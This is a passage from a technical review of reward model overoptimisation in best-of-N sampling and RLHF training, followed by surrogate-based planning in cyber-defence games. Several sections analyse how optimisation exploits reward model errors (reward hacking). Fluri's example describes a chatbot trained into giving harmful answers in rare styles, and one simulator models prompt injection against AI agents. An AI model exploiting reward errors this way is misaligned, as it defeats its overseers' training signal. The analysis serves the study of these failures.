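Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the optimisation gets stronger. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate it. They could then compare the surrogate's score with the gold score for every selected answer.

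As optimisation increased, the surrogate's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. This happened with both best-of-N and training. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one, which for best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score under best-of-N followed

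d·(α − β·d)

which peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose this formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. More comparisons and larger reward models both gave better gold scores.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and studied how much it helps to add comparisons. In a simplified model where the true quality of answers is normally distributed, they proved that the achievable gain grows at most like the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, so squaring M raises this limit by only about 41%. In their experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the gain at the best N (up to 8,192) closely followed the predicted curve, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model.

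In both studies the gold standard is itself a learned model, so the fall in the gold score shows that two models disagree. It doesn't directly show that people would have liked the answers less.

### Which scores best-of-N depends on

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out exactly which part of a reward model best-of-N uses, building on a method from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). For a given question, they replace each answer's score with its quantile u, the share of the language model's possible answers that score lower. They define Q(u) as the average true quality of answers at quantile u.

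If the N answers are independent, their quantiles are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. All of them are below u with probability u^N. The highest quantile therefore has the density N·u^(N−1), which is the derivative of u^N. Best-of-N returns the answer with that quantile, so its expected true quality is

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

Picking the highest-scoring of N sampled answers depends only on the order of the scores. At N = 64, the selected answer has a 47% chance (1 − 0.99^64) of coming from the top 1% of scores.

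Suppose a reward model orders answers perfectly, except that the 1% it scores highest are worthless. Let Q(u) be the true quality of an answer at score quantile u, with Q(u) = u below 0.99 and 0 above. The model still ranks 98% of random pairs correctly.

| N | Chance of selecting from the top 1% | True quality, perfect ordering | True quality, worthless top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
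| 4 | 4% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.00 | 0.08 |

With the faulty model, quality peaks at N = 9 or 10. At N = 64, it is barely better than that of an answer picked at random.

Gui and colleagues also derive the gain from one more answer:

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N·(1 − u) dQ(u)

After N answers, a new one changes the result only if it beats the best so far. The probability that it raises the best score past the level u is u^N·(1 − u). This probability is the weight given to changes in Q at u, and it is largest at u = N/(N + 1). True quality, V, can therefore fall with N only if Q falls somewhere, and a drop in Q near the 99th percentile has its largest effect when N is about 100. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V either does the same or falls from the start, so it is best to stop at the first N where another answer no longer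 helps.

Now suppose that two reward models have the same Q except in the top fraction δ of scores, and that true quality lies between r_min and r_max. Then their values of V(N) differ by at most

(r_max − r_min) · (1 − (1 − δ)^N) ≤ (r_max − r_min) · N·δ

The factor 1 − (1 − δ)^N is the chance that at least one of the N answers is in the faulty part. The same calculation gives a tester's chance of finding a small region. If the top 0.1% is faulty, the difference is at most 0.1% of the quality range at N = 1, 6% at N = 64 and 63% at N = 1,000. Testing best-of-N only up to some N therefore can't rule out a decline at a larger N.

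### How the errors are distributed

Whether Q falls at the top depends on what a very high score implies. Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error, and quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A score of s then requires an error of s − 1 if the answer is correct and s if it is wrong. Given that score, the odds that the answer is correct are the original odds multiplied by p(s − 1)/p(s), where p is the density of the errors. The table gives this factor for a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, a Laplace distribution with scale 1, and Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom. The Laplace distribution's tails fall exponentially. Student's t is heavy-tailed, so very large errors are much more common.

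| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | more than 10^43 | 2.7 | 1.04 |

With Gaussian errors, each extra unit of error is less plausible than the last, so an extreme score is strong evidence of a good answer, and best-of-N keeps improving, though slowly. With Laplace errors, the evidence stops getting stronger, and quality levels off above that of a random answer. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, because a huge error is nearly as likely with a wrong answer as with a correct one. V(N) therefore returns to the quality of a random answer as N grows. If half of all answers are correct and the errors follow the t distribution above, the best N is 11.

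Gao and colleagues had already noted that independent Gaussian noise can't explain the fall in their gold scores, although it would still make the chosen answers score lower than the reward model predicted, through the optimizer's curse. Heavy-tailed errors could explain the fall, and so could errors that are larger for bad answers than for good ones. Gui and colleagues prove that in the second case even Gaussian errors can make best-of-N worse than random selection once N is large enough.

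Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach the same conclusion by comparing the best-scoring correct answer with the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose that both groups have Gaussian scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the wrong ones catch up at roughly

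N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2·(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, N* is about 7. If the second standard deviation is 1.2 instead, N* is about 270,000. So a modest difference in spread, which an accuracy score doesn't measure, can determine whether over-optimisation matters in practice.

### Tests on synthetic and real answers

Gui and colleagues first simulated 162 combinations of error distribution, distribution of true quality, and correlation between score and quality, with N up to 512. In the 54 that used their main quality distribution, true quality never clearly declined as N grew when errors were Gaussian or Laplace. With Student's t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, it declined at every correlation tested. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

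A higher correlation delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. For the heaviest tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32. Another 12 simulations used Gaussian errors whose size depended on answer quality. The decline also occurred in four of the six where bad answers had larger errors, including one where the reward model still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

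For real answers, they used a public collection with 32 answers per question from four language models, on five tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. With 13 reward models, that makes 65 combinations of task and reward model. Their tail statistic is the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring ones, minus the share among all 32. A negative value means the four highest-scoring answers are correct less often than answers chosen at random.

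The statistic was negative in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all six on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. Correctness clearly rose and then fell in only one of the six, peaking at N = 2 and dropping 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. In three others, it clearly fell as soon as N exceeded 1, by up to 17 points.

These six were also poor judges on ordinary comparisons. Their rank accuracy on MBPP+ was between 39% and 54%, where guessing gives 50%, so a standard test would have revealed this. The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often had valid syntax and a description of the function, but this doesn't show that these features caused the high scores.

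Gui and colleagues then tested whether they could use the statistic to set a limit on N. They split the questions in half, computed the statistic and chose a limit on one half, and measured the gain on the other. The limit clearly helped in 9 of 130 tests. The statistic separated these cases from the rest with an AUC of 0.983, which is the probability that a randomly chosen one of these cases ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen one of the rest. Rank accuracy had an AUC of 0.972, and the difference is within the margin of error.

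In the six bad combinations, the limit raised correctness by 9.2 points on average. A softer rule, which picks randomly from all 32 answers but favours those with high scores, did equally well. The tail statistic has the advantage of indicating roughly which N is risky, but it needs answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

A pool of 32 answers gives little evidence about the extreme top of the scores, because even at N = 32 only 28% of selections come from the top 1%. In a separate experiment with 256 answers per question on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and GSM8K, four reward models showed no statistically clear decline when given both the question and the answer. One of them declined on MATH-500 when given only the answer, losing 6.0 points between N = 4 and N = 256. But it didn't clearly decline when a placeholder replaced the question in the normal chat format,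 so the unfamiliar format may have caused the earlier drop.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds the problem under ordinary conditions: with standard best-of-N, accuracy on GSM8K rises and then falls as N increases. The choice of reward model may explain the different results. The language models and reward models in the public collection also date from 2024 or earlier, so 6 in 65 is not an estimate for current systems.

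### What accuracy predicts

RewardBench 2 is a broader test of whether ordinary accuracy is good enough. It has 1,865 questions in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In five of the six, the reward model must score the one correct answer above all three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

Malik and colleagues compared these scores with how well the reward models performed in use. For best-of-N, they had each of 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on those benchmarks. This agrees with Gui and colleagues' finding that rank accuracy is a good guide at moderate N. But with N = 16, only 15% of selections come from the top 1% of scores. The 113 models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier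 to get.

For training, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The benchmark could identify poor reward models but not rank the better ones. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. The language model performed much worse when the reward model was built from a different base model, even if that reward model had one of the highest benchmark scores. A mismatch between the questions used to train the two also lowered performance. They conclude that a good accuracy score is necessary but not sufficient for training.

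### Errors that matter in training

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses training that maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. In the optimal model, the probability of each answer is its original probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A smaller β therefore means stronger optimisation.

Their theorem makes two assumptions. True quality is uniform between 0 and 1 over the original model's answers, so that 0.9 means better than 90% of them. The reward model may order answers wrongly, but its scores have the same uniform distribution, and each level of quality gets one score. Then the KL divergence depends only on β, not on which answers the reward model gets wrong, and the expected true quality after training is

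∫ Q(u)·exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du

where Q(u) is again the true quality of answers with score u. This is the best-of-N formula with an exponential weight in place of N·u^(N−1). At β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the total weight and the bottom tenth less than 0.01%.

Zhang and colleagues compare a reward model that reverses the order of the best c% of answers with one that reverses the worst c%. The formula gives these values for true quality.

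| 1/β | All correct | Worst 50% reversed | Worst 90% reversed | Best 50% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.52 |

When a reward model ranks the best half of answers in reverse order, answer quality shows the familiar rise and then fall as optimisation gets stronger. Reversing the worst half has almost no effect. A reward model that orders only the best tenth correctly gives nearly ideal results under strong optimisation, but under weak optimisation it makes answers worse than no training would.

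Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the best answers is what matters, but the weight in the formula depends on an answer's score, not its true quality. In their comparison, high scores still go to high-quality answers, because reversed answers stay within their own part of the range. If only the best 10% are reversed, strong optimisation still ends at quality 0.90. The damage is much greater if bad answers get top scores, as with the worthless 1% above. A reward model could make that mistake even if it ordered all the good answers correctly.

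### Rubrics refined on great answers

Very good answers are rare in the output of the model being trained, so a reward model has few of them to learn from. Zhang and colleagues take them from stronger models instead. An ordinary reward model might learn to recognise the stronger models' style, so the researchers score answers with a rubric for each question. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is the weighted share that it meets.

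GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the question alone. It is then given two good answers and adds or changes criteria to capture what distinguishes them. In the iterative version, each round compares the two answers that score highest under the current rubric. For one medical question, two strong answers were tied until the rubric required answers to call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

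They used these rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of the finished Qwen3-8B. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" set from a wider group of strong models. The last two columns show how often the rubric matched GPT-4.1's choice of the better answer in pairs of strong answers and in pairs of weak ones. Ties counted as wrong.

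| Rubric refined on | Wins, general | Wins, health | Wins, finance | Agreement, strong answers | Agreement, weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (question only) | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| 1 good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| 1 great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| 4 great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| 4 great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

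The cleanest comparison is between one good pair and one great pair, because only the quality of the answers changes. As the theorem predicts, the great pair improved agreement on strong answers, slightly reduced it on weak ones, and produced a better model after training in all three areas. The last two rows fit the theorem less well, since the diverse pairs produced the best model after training despite slightly lower agreement on strong answers.

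GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so part of the gain could come from a closer match to its preferences. Scores on separate professional benchmarks also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351 in health and from 0.269 to 0.302 in finance. In longer training runs, the models trained with question-only or single-pair rubrics peaked early and then quickly got worse. Those trained with rubrics from the four diverse pairs also got worse, but much later.

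### Low error and high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a low average error guarantees a good result after training. They measure the result by regret, scaled so that 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 the worst. Let D be the distribution of the reward model's training data over all inputs, which for a language model are question-answer pairs.

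In one direction the answer is reassuring. If D gives every input some positive probability, then for any regret L above 0 there is an expected error ε small enough to guarantee a regret below L. Lukas Fluri explains in a summary on the forum LessWrong how small it has to be. The guarantee holds if ε, as a fraction of the range of rewards, is below a bound that is never more than

L · (probability of the rarest input) / √2

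and the bound can't be relaxed by more than a factor of √2. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10^−470. No reward model will reach an error that small.

In the other direction, take any ε and suppose that some bad behaviour, with a regret of at least L, uses only inputs whose total probability under D is below ε. A reward model can then give those inputs the highest possible reward and be exactly right everywhere else. Its expected error is below ε, yet the bad behaviour is optimal according to its scores.

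No data distribution is safe if there are at least 1/ε bad behaviours that have no inputs in common. For an ε of 1%, 100 such behaviours are enough, because at least one must have a probability of 1% or less. Fluri's example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. It could give the harmful answer in many languages or odd styles, and at least one of them will be rare in the training data. If the reward model scores the answer too highly in that style, its average error hardly changes, but training can make it the chatbot's usual answer.

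Penalising the model for moving away from the original doesn't remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for training with a KL penalty when the original model gives bad answers a low enough probability. The original model is safe because it rarely gives bad answers, but data sampled from it therefore contain almost none for the reward model to learn from.

These results describe the worst reward model that meets the error limit, and Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case. How often ordinary training produces a reward model this bad is an open question. Best-of-N tests with 32 or 256 answers can't answer it, because answers that would almost never appear in a pool of that size can become common once the language model is trained against the reward model.

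## Cyber-defence games: planning against an attacker when some outcomes are predicted, not simulated

Optimisation can find a reward model's errors without anyone intending harm, but the defender of a computer network faces a deliberate attacker who changes tactics when the defence changes. Planners can treat this as a game in which each side chooses a strategy, which is a plan for what to do in every situation. A simulator can estimate how well each side does on average for any pair of strategies.

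*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) describes one such simulator. The attacker breaks into devices using exploits from a public US database of software vulnerabilities, while the defender tries to keep intruders out without interrupting too much useful work. The defender knows how each device is set up but has to look for intrusions, and the attacker has to scout out the devices it doesn't control. The attacker may also have "zero-days", exploits that the defender doesn't know about. Both sides know the probability distribution that the exploits come from, but only the attacker knows which ones it has.

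Suppose that the defender has n_D strategies and the attacker n_A. Let D_ij be the defender's average payoff when defence i meets attack j, and A_ij the attacker's. Both sides usually randomise, so let p_i and q_j be the probabilities with which they play each strategy. The pair (p, q) is a Nash equilibrium if neither side can do better by switching to another strategy. The defender's regret measures how much it could gain by switching:

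max over i of Σ_j q_j·D_ij − Σ_i Σ_j p_i·q_j·D_ij

The attacker's regret is defined in the same way, and the exploitability of (p, q) is the larger of the two regrets. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, an exploitability of 0.05 means that neither side could gain more than 5% of the payoff range by switching strategies.

Planners rarely know all the useful strategies in advance. A common method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), starts with a few strategies on each side and finds an equilibrium. It then trains a new strategy for each side against the other's current mix, adds both to the set and repeats. Finding the equilibrium takes milliseconds, but estimating the payoff for each pair of strategies takes many simulator runs, and 14 strategies on each side make 196 pairs. A surrogate can avoid most of these runs by predicting some payoffs from the ones already simulated. The target function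 is the simulator's average payoff for a pair, and the input domain is the set of pairs.

### Errors that change the defence and errors that don't

A small example shows why the size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does. Three servers are worth 10, 10 and 1, and the defender has one unit of protection to divide among them. The loss at a server is its value times its unprotected share, and the attacker picks the server where the loss is largest. The best defence gives half of the protection to each of the first two servers, for a loss of 5.

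| Values the defender assumes | Protection | True loss at each server | Loss after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 1 (correct) | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 5, 5, 1 | 5 |
| 10, 10, 3 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 5, 5, 1 | 5 |
| 12, 10, 1 | 0.545, 0.455, 0 | 4.55, 5.45, 1 | 5.45 |

Overrating the first server by 2 draws protection away from the second, which the attacker then targets. Overrating the third by 2 gives the same mean squared error but changes nothing. Even overrating the third by 4 is harmless, because the defender moves protection to it only if its assumed value is above 5, yet this mistake has a larger worst-case error than the harmful one.

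### Weighting errors by how often the opponent plays

*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of games estimated from simulations, calls an equilibrium "spurious" if it exists in the estimated game but not in the true one. Such an equilibrium may still be nearly as good as a true one. In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018), Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues proved that any equilibrium of the estimated game has an exploitability of at most 2τ in the true game, where τ is the largest payoff error.

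This bound is of little use if a surrogate is accurate only for the pairs that matter. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, therefore weight each error by how often the opponent plays the strategy concerned. Let Δ_ij be the estimated minus the true payoff of the defender, let (p, q) be an equilibrium of the estimated game, and define

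E = max over i of Σ_j q_j·|Δ_ij|

The defender's regret in the true game is then at most 2E. The proof has three steps:

1. Against the attacker's mix q, the true payoff of any defence i is at most E above its estimated payoff.
2. The estimated payoff of i is no higher than that of p, because p is a best response to q in the estimated game.
3. The estimated payoff of p is at most E above its true payoff, because it is an average over defences whose estimates are each off by at most E.

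So no defence can beat p by more than 2E. The same argument applies to the attacker, with the errors in its payoffs weighted by p.

For example, suppose the attacker plays three strategies with probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0%, and the defender's payoffs against them are off by 0.02, 0.05 and 0.9. The older bound is 1.8, which is useless when payoffs run from 0 to 1. The new bound on the defender's regret is 2 × (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.064.

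An attack that the attacker never plays can still matter, though, because the attacker might gain by switching to it. A pair is irrelevant to both regrets only if neither side plays its strategy in that pair. If the defender's mix contains s_D strategies and the attacker's s_A, the number of relevant pairs is

n_D·s_A + n_A·s_D − s_D·s_A

With 21 strategies on each side, this is 80 of the 441 pairs when each mix contains two strategies, and 360 when each contains 12.

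A tighter version of the bound also accounts for the direction of errors. Regret can come from underrating an alternative or overrating the strategies in play, but not from the opposite errors.

### Choosing which pairs to simulate

Lanier and colleagues use this idea in a method called regret-weighted payoff sampling (RWPS), which spends a limited number of simulator runs as follows.

1. **Describe the strategies.** Give each one a numerical description without running the simulator, for instance by recording how it acts in 32 fixed test situations.
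2. **Train the surrogate.** Three small neural networks learn to predict payoffs from the descriptions of the two strategies. Each trains on a different random resample of all the payoffs simulated so far, including those from earlier rounds of PSRO. Their mean is the prediction, and their disagreement σ_ij measures its uncertainty.
3. **Estimate which strategies matter.** Solve the game 32 times, each time with a random 80% of the strategies and with random draws from the surrogate's predictions for the missing payoffs. Average the resulting probabilities, then blend them with a uniform distribution that has a weight of 25%. This keeps every strategy in consideration even if all 32 solutions leave it out.
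4. **Score the missing pairs.** The score is p_i·q_j·σ_ij, using the blended probabilities. It is high if both sides probably play these strategies and the prediction is uncertain.
5. **Simulate.** Each time, simulate the pair with the highest score with a probability of 85%, and a random pair otherwise. Retrain the surrogate after each third of the budget.
6. **Solve the game.** Use simulated payoffs where they exist and predictions elsewhere.

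The score doesn't quite match the theory, because it favours pairs in which both sides play their strategies, although pairs with only one such strategy can also affect regret. Lanier and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work develop a score that targets all the relevant pairs.

### Tests on synthetic games and simulators

They first tested RWPS on games with 21 strategies per side whose true payoffs they knew. In one, each strategy has a hidden quality, and a simple formula computes the payoffs from the qualities of the two strategies played. The other is a version of Colonel Blotto, in which each side divides five soldiers among three battlefields. PSRO started with three strategies on each side and had 14 by the end. The table gives the final exploitability, averaged over 16 runs.

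| Method | Simulator runs | Hidden quality | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Search around the pairs with the lowest regret so far | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Random pairs, one flat value for the rest | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Progressive sampling, which aims for accuracy everywhere | 256 | 0.223 | 0.627 |
| Simulating every pair | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

In the hidden-quality game, RWPS did about as well as simulating every pair, with a third of the runs. Its small lead is not statistically significant. In Colonel Blotto, simulating every pair was clearly better. The equilibrium in that game uses 12 strategies on each side, so 82% of the pairs are relevant, and the surrogate predicts the payoffs poorly.

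About 62% of the improvement over random pairs with a flat value came from the surrogate's predictions, and the other 38% came from the choice of pairs. When Lanier and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random numbers in a smaller test, RWPS no longer beat the search around low-regret pairs (0.060 compared with 0.053).

They then turned to cyber-defence simulators. In CyGym, each side had six strategies, and 25 of the 36 payoffs were already known. RWPS reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one of the 11 missing pairs, while the other methods needed most of the 11 or never reached that level. Choosing pairs at random worked nearly as well if the surrogate predicted the remaining payoffs.

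The choice of pairs made more difference on a new simulator whose hosts are AI agents. The attacker hides instructions in content that the agents read (prompt injection), and the defender can audit, reset or isolate the agents. With 13 of 49 payoffs missing, RWPS needed one simulated pair to reach the exploitability that random choice reached with four. The neural networks predicted the missing payoffs worse than a plain average would have, so both versions used a simpler model that combines an effect for each defence with one for each attack.

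On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, all the methods that were able to run any simulations did about equally well. The payoffs differed by less than the noise in the simulations, so it hardly mattered which pairs a method chose.

All three tests filled only small gaps in small tables. They show that RWPS can save simulator runs, but not how it would do on a large network with hundreds of strategies.

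### What a guarantee costs

Across 240 runs on the synthetic games, the older bound was typically 11.4 times the actual exploitability, while the tighter version of the new bound was typically 2.3 times. But computing either bound requires the true payoffs, which someone using the surrogate in practice doesn't have.

Lanier and colleagues therefore also derive a certificate that uses only simulated payoffs. It assigns the highest possible payoff to every unsimulated alternative, to avoid underestimating any of them, and adds a margin for noise. In the hidden-quality game, after four runs for each of the 80 relevant pairs, the certificate guaranteed an exploitability below about 0.94, while the actual value was 0.017.

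About half of this gap is the margin for noise, which is 0.48 with only four runs per pair. Much of the rest arises because the computed equilibrium used slightly different strategies from the true one, so the certificate still had to use the highest payoff for some pairs. With all the relevant pairs covered, guaranteeing 0.25 would take 1,280 runs, and guaranteeing 0.05 would take 32,640. Simulating all 441 pairs four times each would take 1,764 runs and still not guarantee 0.05. The paper's conclusion describes its bounds as both four to six times tighter than the old one and computable without the true payoffs, but the measured improvement is for the version that needs those payoffs.

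### Attacks that look alike to the surrogate

Two attacks can behave identically in all 32 test situations but very differently elsewhere. They then have the same description, so the surrogate predicts the same payoffs for both. If simulations have shown that one is weak, the surrogate will confidently predict that the other is weak too.

Lanier and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for choosing pairs can reliably avoid this problem if it uses only the descriptions and the payoffs simulated so far. Suppose a game has many copies of a weak attack, and the budget leaves at least one copy unsimulated. If that copy were replaced with a devastating attack that has the same description, the rule would receive the same data, choose the same pairs and never simulate the new attack. This resembles the fooling-function argument, in which two different targets have the same values at every sample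 point.

The random choices in step 5 avoid this trap because they eventually reach every attack, but this can take many rounds. With 14 strategies per side and ten simulated pairs per round, they have only about a 10% chance per round of reaching a particular unsimulated attack. In the tests, varying the share of random choices between 0 and 30% made little difference, but none of the test games contained such a trap.

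A more systematic remedy is to simulate every attack against every defence in the defender's mix, and every defence against every attack in the attacker's mix. If the equilibrium changes, the planner simulates the newly relevant pairs and solves the game again. This takes at most n_D + n_A rounds and finds any attack in the table that beats the current defence, regardless of how the attack is described. The amount of simulation needed depends on how many strategies the equilibrium uses.

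### Training for the defender's outcome

RWPS takes the game into account when choosing its data but still trains the surrogate to minimise squared error. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) changes the training objective instead. In its games, a defender such as a park ranger sets the probability that each place is protected, and an attacker such as a poacher then chooses where to strike. The surrogate predicts the attacker's choices from records of past attacks.

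They use an example with two targets to show how much the direction of an error can matter. Suppose a successful attack on either target harms the defender equally, but the attacker values the targets at 0.8 and 0.2. The defender estimates these values and protects each target with a probability equal to its estimate. Estimates of 0.7 and 0.3 have the same mean squared error as estimates of 0.9 and 0.1. With the first pair, the attacker strikes the first target and succeeds 30% of the time. With the second pair, the attacker strikes the second target and succeeds 90% of the time.

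Game-focused learning trains the surrogate for the outcome of the defence:

1. Predict the attacks.
2. Compute the best defence against them.
3. Estimate how real attackers would respond to that defence.
4. Adjust the surrogate to improve the defender's result.

The third step is hard because the records cover only attackers' responses to the defences used at the time. Perrault and colleagues assume that the probability of an attack on place i is proportional to exp(w·c_i + φ_i), where c_i is the probability that the place is protected, w is a negative number that measures deterrence, and φ_i is the place's attractiveness. Once w is known, φ_i can be worked out from past attacks, and the formula then predicts how attackers would respond to any other defence.

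They tested this on data from experiments in which people played the attacker. The game-focused model predicted attacks less accurately than an ordinary model, with a cross-entropy (a standard measure of prediction error) 2–20% higher, but it gave the defender better results. This improvement was statistically significant in games with 24 places and borderline in games with eight. In simulations, the game-focused model's errors were smaller at the places that mattered most to the defender, and its advantage shrank as training data grew.

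A model trained in this way may be less useful for other decisions. Wang, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Automatically Learning Compact Quality-aware Surrogates for Optimization Problems*, warn of this and note that the training is slow because it solves the decision problem at every step. If the defender's priorities change, errors that were harmless can become harmful.

### When a better prediction gives a worse result

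Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, study a player who has to predict the state of the world, which the opponent can see. They prove that a more accurate prediction can lead to a lower payoff.

In their example, a defender divides patrols among nine cells whose true values are 1, 0, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 0 and 1. If the attacker strikes a cell of value v that has a share α of the patrols, the defender's average payoff is v·(2α − 1). One prediction gives every cell a value of 1. The defender then spreads the patrols evenly, the attacker strikes the cell worth 3, and the defender's payoff is 3 × (2/9 − 1) = −2.33. Another prediction gives the middle cell a value of 9 and all the others 0, which is less accurate by any standard measure. But it leads the defender to put more than half of the patrols on the most valuable cell, so the attacker strikes elsewhere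 and the defender's payoff is −1 at worst.

A perfect prediction would give −0.79, so it is still best in this game. A perfect prediction is always best when the defender commits to a strategy first and correctly anticipates the response. Handina and colleagues show that a correct prediction can leave a player worse off than a wrong one if the player would otherwise settle for a Nash equilibrium. In one of their games, the player chooses a number a between 0 and 1, the opponent's best response is b = a/2 + 1/4, and the player's payoff is b − (a − b)²/2. The Nash equilibrium is a = b = 1/2, with a payoff of 0.50. A wrong prediction that leads the player to choose a = 3/4 raises the payoff to 0.62, because the opponent responds with a higher b. The wrong prediction helps only because it makes the player act as if committed to a choice. A player who knew the truth and could commit would choose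 a = 1 and get 0.72.

They also compared ordinary training with a method that alternates between training for accuracy and for the defender's payoff. One game used the movements of 15 elephants in a Namibian park, and the other used passenger numbers at 123 subway stations in Manhattan.

| Training | Elephants: mean absolute error | Elephants: defender's payoff | Subway: mean absolute error | Subway: defender's payoff |
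|---|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 0.110 | −0.83 | 0.409 | −13.61 |
| Alternating | 0.458 | −0.17 | 0.736 | −12.58 |

In both games, the less accurate model led to better defence, by a wide margin in the elephant game and by about 8% in the subway game. The payoffs assume an attacker who sees the true state and the defender's patrol probabilities and responds perfectly.

### If the attacker breaks the assumptions

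In security games, the attacker is usually assumed to know how likely each place is to be protected, though not where the guards are today, and to choose whatever is best for itself. In the example with the three servers, an attacker who knows less or makes mistakes can only do less damage, because its gain is the defender's loss. In many of the other games here, the two sides value outcomes differently. If an attacker wants to cause damage but is modelled as wanting to steal, it may choose an attack that is unprofitable in the model. Low exploitability doesn't limit the defender's loss in that case, because it limits only what each side could gain under its own assumed payoffs.

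Models of imperfect attackers create a different risk. A defender who counts on the attacker's mistakes may leave a place weakly protected because people rarely attack it, and a more careful attacker can exploit that.

An attacker can also mislead a defender who learns from past attacks. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two places that matter equally to the defender, while the attacker values them at 3 and 1. A defender who knows this protects the first with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4, so an attack on the first succeeds a quarter of the time. If the attacker behaves as if it valued both equally, the defender learns to protect each half of the time, and an attack on the first then succeeds half of the time. More accurate learning doesn't help, because the data are misleading.

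Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker does best by steering the defender towards the strategy that is safest against the worst possible attacker, which the defender could have computed without any data on the attacker. One defence is to commit in advance to deviating slightly from whatever strategy the data suggest. For example, if the defender protects the second place with a probability of 0.49 instead of 0.5, an attacker who pretends to value both places equally has to strike there to keep up the pretence, and gains less than it would have by being honest.

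These guarantees cover only the attacks in the table. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) points out that an equilibrium among a few strategies can have a large regret in the full game. In extreme cases, no other combination of those strategies has a larger regret. PSRO reduces this risk by training new attacks until training no longer finds a better one, but a better one may still exist. Researchers found this in Go when they trained opponents specifically to beat one very strong program.

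## Go: a superhuman program that loses to an opponent trained to find its blind spots

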